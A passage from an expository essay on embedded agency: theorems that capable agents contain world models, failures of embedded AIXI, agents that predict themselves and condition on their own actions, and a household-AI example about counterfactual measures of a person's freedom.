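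With δ = 0.1, the bound for this lever is 0.09 when n = 51 and 0.03 when n = 501. Even an agent with a tenth of the best possible chance of success would have to encode the probability to within 0.09 if n = 501. The bound is much less informative about rare events. For an event with probability 0.001, the bound is 0.007 when n = 51 and δ = 0.1, so the agent's policy might not distinguish that event from one that never happens.

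An agent that cares only about the next state doesn't need a model in this sense. It only needs a good action for each goal, and those actions don't determine the probabilities. Richens and colleagues also ran their method on agents trained in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

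The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions for δ below one half. The limit is there because an agent that chose its arm by coin toss would always get at least half the best possible chance of success, and we could learn nothing from its choice. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough, such as a choice between succeeding r times in a row and failing s times in a row.

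The result for partly observed worlds applies even to a world where every state looks the same. The goals have no deadline, so after raising an arm the agent can move at random until it happens to have pulled the lever often enough. It only needs to know which arm to raise. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if delay were penalized, and that it does fail in a world where every state looks the same if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the hidden states.

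None of these theorems shows that an agent uses its model to plan. They also don't imply that we can predict what an agent would do elsewhere from a record of what it did. Bellot, Richens and Everitt show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that such records only partly determine how a competent agent would act after a change. In the example of the light and the prize, a record in which nobody touched the light fits both an agent that would still follow the light if someone did touch it and an agent that would not.

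An agent also needs less causal knowledge to meet many goals than to perform well under many changes to its world. If two parts of the world always change together, the agent can meet every goal without knowing which one causes the other to change. It needs to know this only if somebody directly changes one of them.

### Is the agent part of the world it models?

The theorem on goals places the agent outside its world, and two of its assumptions are hard to satisfy from inside. One is that the agent can get from any state to any other. An agent that its world can destroy can't do this, because it can't undo its own destruction. The Game of Life violates this assumption more generally, since a glider can destroy Salo and Törmä's patch and nothing can rebuild it.

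It also assumes that the world responds only to what the agent does. When we give the agent a new goal, we change its policy and keep the same transition probabilities. This fails for the would-be guard whose interviewer reads its program, if the program includes its goal. The guard's chance of being hired then depends on whether that goal is to steal, so there is no single P(hired | applies) to recover. We could add the program to the state description, but then the agent is no longer outside the world.

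An embedded automaton whose inputs form a complete boundary comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, because the outside affects it only through those inputs. But the theorem still applies only if the automaton can't suffer permanent damage and nothing outside responds to its program except through its outputs. The theorems therefore support the claim that capable agents know what their outputs do, but not the claim that they know what would happen if their programs chose differently.

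### An ideal agent that treats its actions as evidence

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical ideal of a learning agent. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, adjusts the weights as it observes, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. It treats its actions as coming from outside the world, like a player's in a video game.

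*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies the most direct way to put AIXI inside its world, which is to use one universal predictor for the whole sequence of actions and observations. With this predictor, the agent is called joint AIXI, and each action it takes shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted that action, as in the slot machine example.

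In their test world, the agent observes whatever bit it outputs. AIXI's usual predictor learns this world for any sequence of actions, but the joint predictor sometimes fails to. For some sequences, the probability it gives to the correct observation keeps falling short of 1 by at least a fixed amount, however long the sequence continues.

No program can produce such a sequence, so an adversary would have to choose it. This doesn't make joint AIXI safe, because its own choices are not computable either and lie outside the hypotheses it considers. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one of the harmful sequences itself.

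Wyeth and Hutter also found a partial fix. The universal predictor's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs never output another symbol. If we rescale them to add up to 1, the joint predictor learns every deterministic computable world, whatever actions the agent takes. They doubt that this result extends to worlds that involve chance, but the question is open. This embedded agent therefore does fail, but in fewer cases than researchers had usually assumed.

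### Agents that predict themselves

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) also use a single predictor for an agent and its world. They call each hypothesis a universe because it describes how both the agent and everything else behave. Ortega and colleagues would have the agent treat its own actions as interventions, but Meulemans and colleagues have it condition on them, both because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow for interventions, and because conditioning makes new forms of cooperation possible.

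They guard against delusion with a condition called a grain of truth, which requires the agent to give positive weight to the universe it is in, including a correct account of its own behaviour. They prove that the agent's predictions then converge to the true probabilities along the history that actually occurs.

The two doors illustrate this condition. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.99 to the hypothesis that it always picks the right door, and 0.01 to the hypothesis that its picks have nothing to do with the prize. It then expects to find the prize with probability 0.995. It takes two rounds on average to open an empty door, which rules out the first hypothesis, and from then on the agent correctly expects 1/2. If the second hypothesis had started with zero weight, the agent could never have come to believe it. The slot machine model had this flaw because none of its five hypotheses described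 an uninformed imitator. They all described an expert who knew the best machine.

The guarantee doesn't protect an agent whose first mistake is fatal. It also doesn't cover actions the agent never takes. As in the five-and-ten problem, an agent can keep avoiding the better option because of a false belief it never tests.

The condition is hard to meet when several agents predict one another. Adding the first agent's policy to the second agent's hypotheses may change the second agent's policy, which we then have to add to the first agent's hypotheses, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues prove that some predictors already allow for agents using the same predictor, so the process has a consistent end point. Like AIXI, these predictors are ideals that no computer could run exactly.

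Conditioning matters most when agents resemble each other. Consider again the two machines that can each take 5 points or give 10 to the other, and suppose the left machine thinks the other will make the same choice as it does with probability r. Its expected scores are

giving: 10r

taking: 5r + 15(1 − r) = 15 − 10r

If the agent conditions on its own choice, giving is better whenever r is above 3/4, so it doesn't need to be certain that the other machine is a copy. If it treats its choice as an intervention on itself alone, taking always gains 5 points.

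Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent should expect from the start that other agents resemble it to some degree. A universe with two agents that share much of their code has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents of the same complexity, because the shared code is described only once. A predictor that gives simpler universes more weight therefore treats its own behaviour as evidence about how others behave. They prove that some link of this kind between an agent's own behaviour and that of others exists for every universal predictor they consider.

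Conditioning on the action gives a bad answer for the doors and arguably a good one for the copies. The difference is whether the link between action and outcome still holds when the agent chooses for its own reasons. The expert's choice matched the prize because the expert could see the prize, but the model's choice has no such connection to it. Two copies still match when they deliberate, because both run the same deliberation. An agent that learns only P(outcome | action) can't tell these cases apart. To do so, it also needs a hypothesis about why its action and the outcome are correlated.

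### What somebody else could have done

An AI meant to respect people's freedom has to reason about their actions as well as its own. In *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, tailcalled points out that a large part of being free is being able to influence things, which makes freedom a counterfactual idea. You can ask what would happen if you chose otherwise by varying your own action. The AI has to vary that same action in its own model, where you are part of the environment and it may already have predicted what you will do.

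Suppose Ana goes for a walk every evening, leaving by the front door or the garden door. A household AI predicts which door she will use and locks the other for security. Over 200 evenings she tries each door 100 times, and for each door the prediction is right 95 times. Tonight the AI predicts the front door and locks the garden door. The chance that the garden door opens depends on what we mean by supposing that she tries it:

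| Supposition | Chance that the garden door opens |
|---|---|
| We pick one of the past evenings when she tried it | 95% |
| We pick any past evening and send her there by a coin toss | 50% |
| She tries it tonight, with the lock as it is | 0% |

If the AI has learned only from Ana's choices and whether the doors opened, its model gives the first answer, because her choice is evidence about the prediction and the prediction controls the lock. But whether she is free to use the garden door tonight depends on the third answer. The AI can get this right by including the lock in its model and holding it fixed while varying her choice.

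The AI could still draw the wrong conclusion if it judged her freedom by how often she gets through the door she tries. She gets through 95 per cent of the time now, and with perfect predictions she would get through every time, even though one of the two doors would be locked every evening. By this standard, the AI could remove any option it was sure she wouldn't take without making her less free. A better measure counts an option even if she is very unlikely to choose it.

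Once the AI has locked a door, Ana can't change her mind and use it. The AI's designers might reply that if she had wanted to use the garden door, she would have put on her boots, and the AI would have noticed and unlocked it. That may be true, but it imagines her acting differently before the AI made its prediction, so it shows only that she can use either door if she decides early enough. If the AI's predictions were perfect, she would never try a locked door, so the records would never show that she had lost that option.

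We also have to decide which alternatives count as Ana's options. tailcalled notes that engineers can imagine replacing an AI's code with any other code, but that this isn't a practical way to think about people, whose personalities, goals and abilities we should take into account. Suppose the garden door has a keypad, and nobody has told Ana the code. Some sequence of finger movements would open the door, but she doesn't know which, so when we're asking about her freedom, it seems right to say she can't open it. That means counting only what she could do on purpose with what she knows, rather than every movement her fingers could make.

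To judge whether she is free, the AI should hold her knowledge and abilities fixed but let her goals vary. If it held her goals fixed too, and its model implied that she never wants to use the garden door, it would not count using that door as one of her options, and locking it would seem to take nothing from her.
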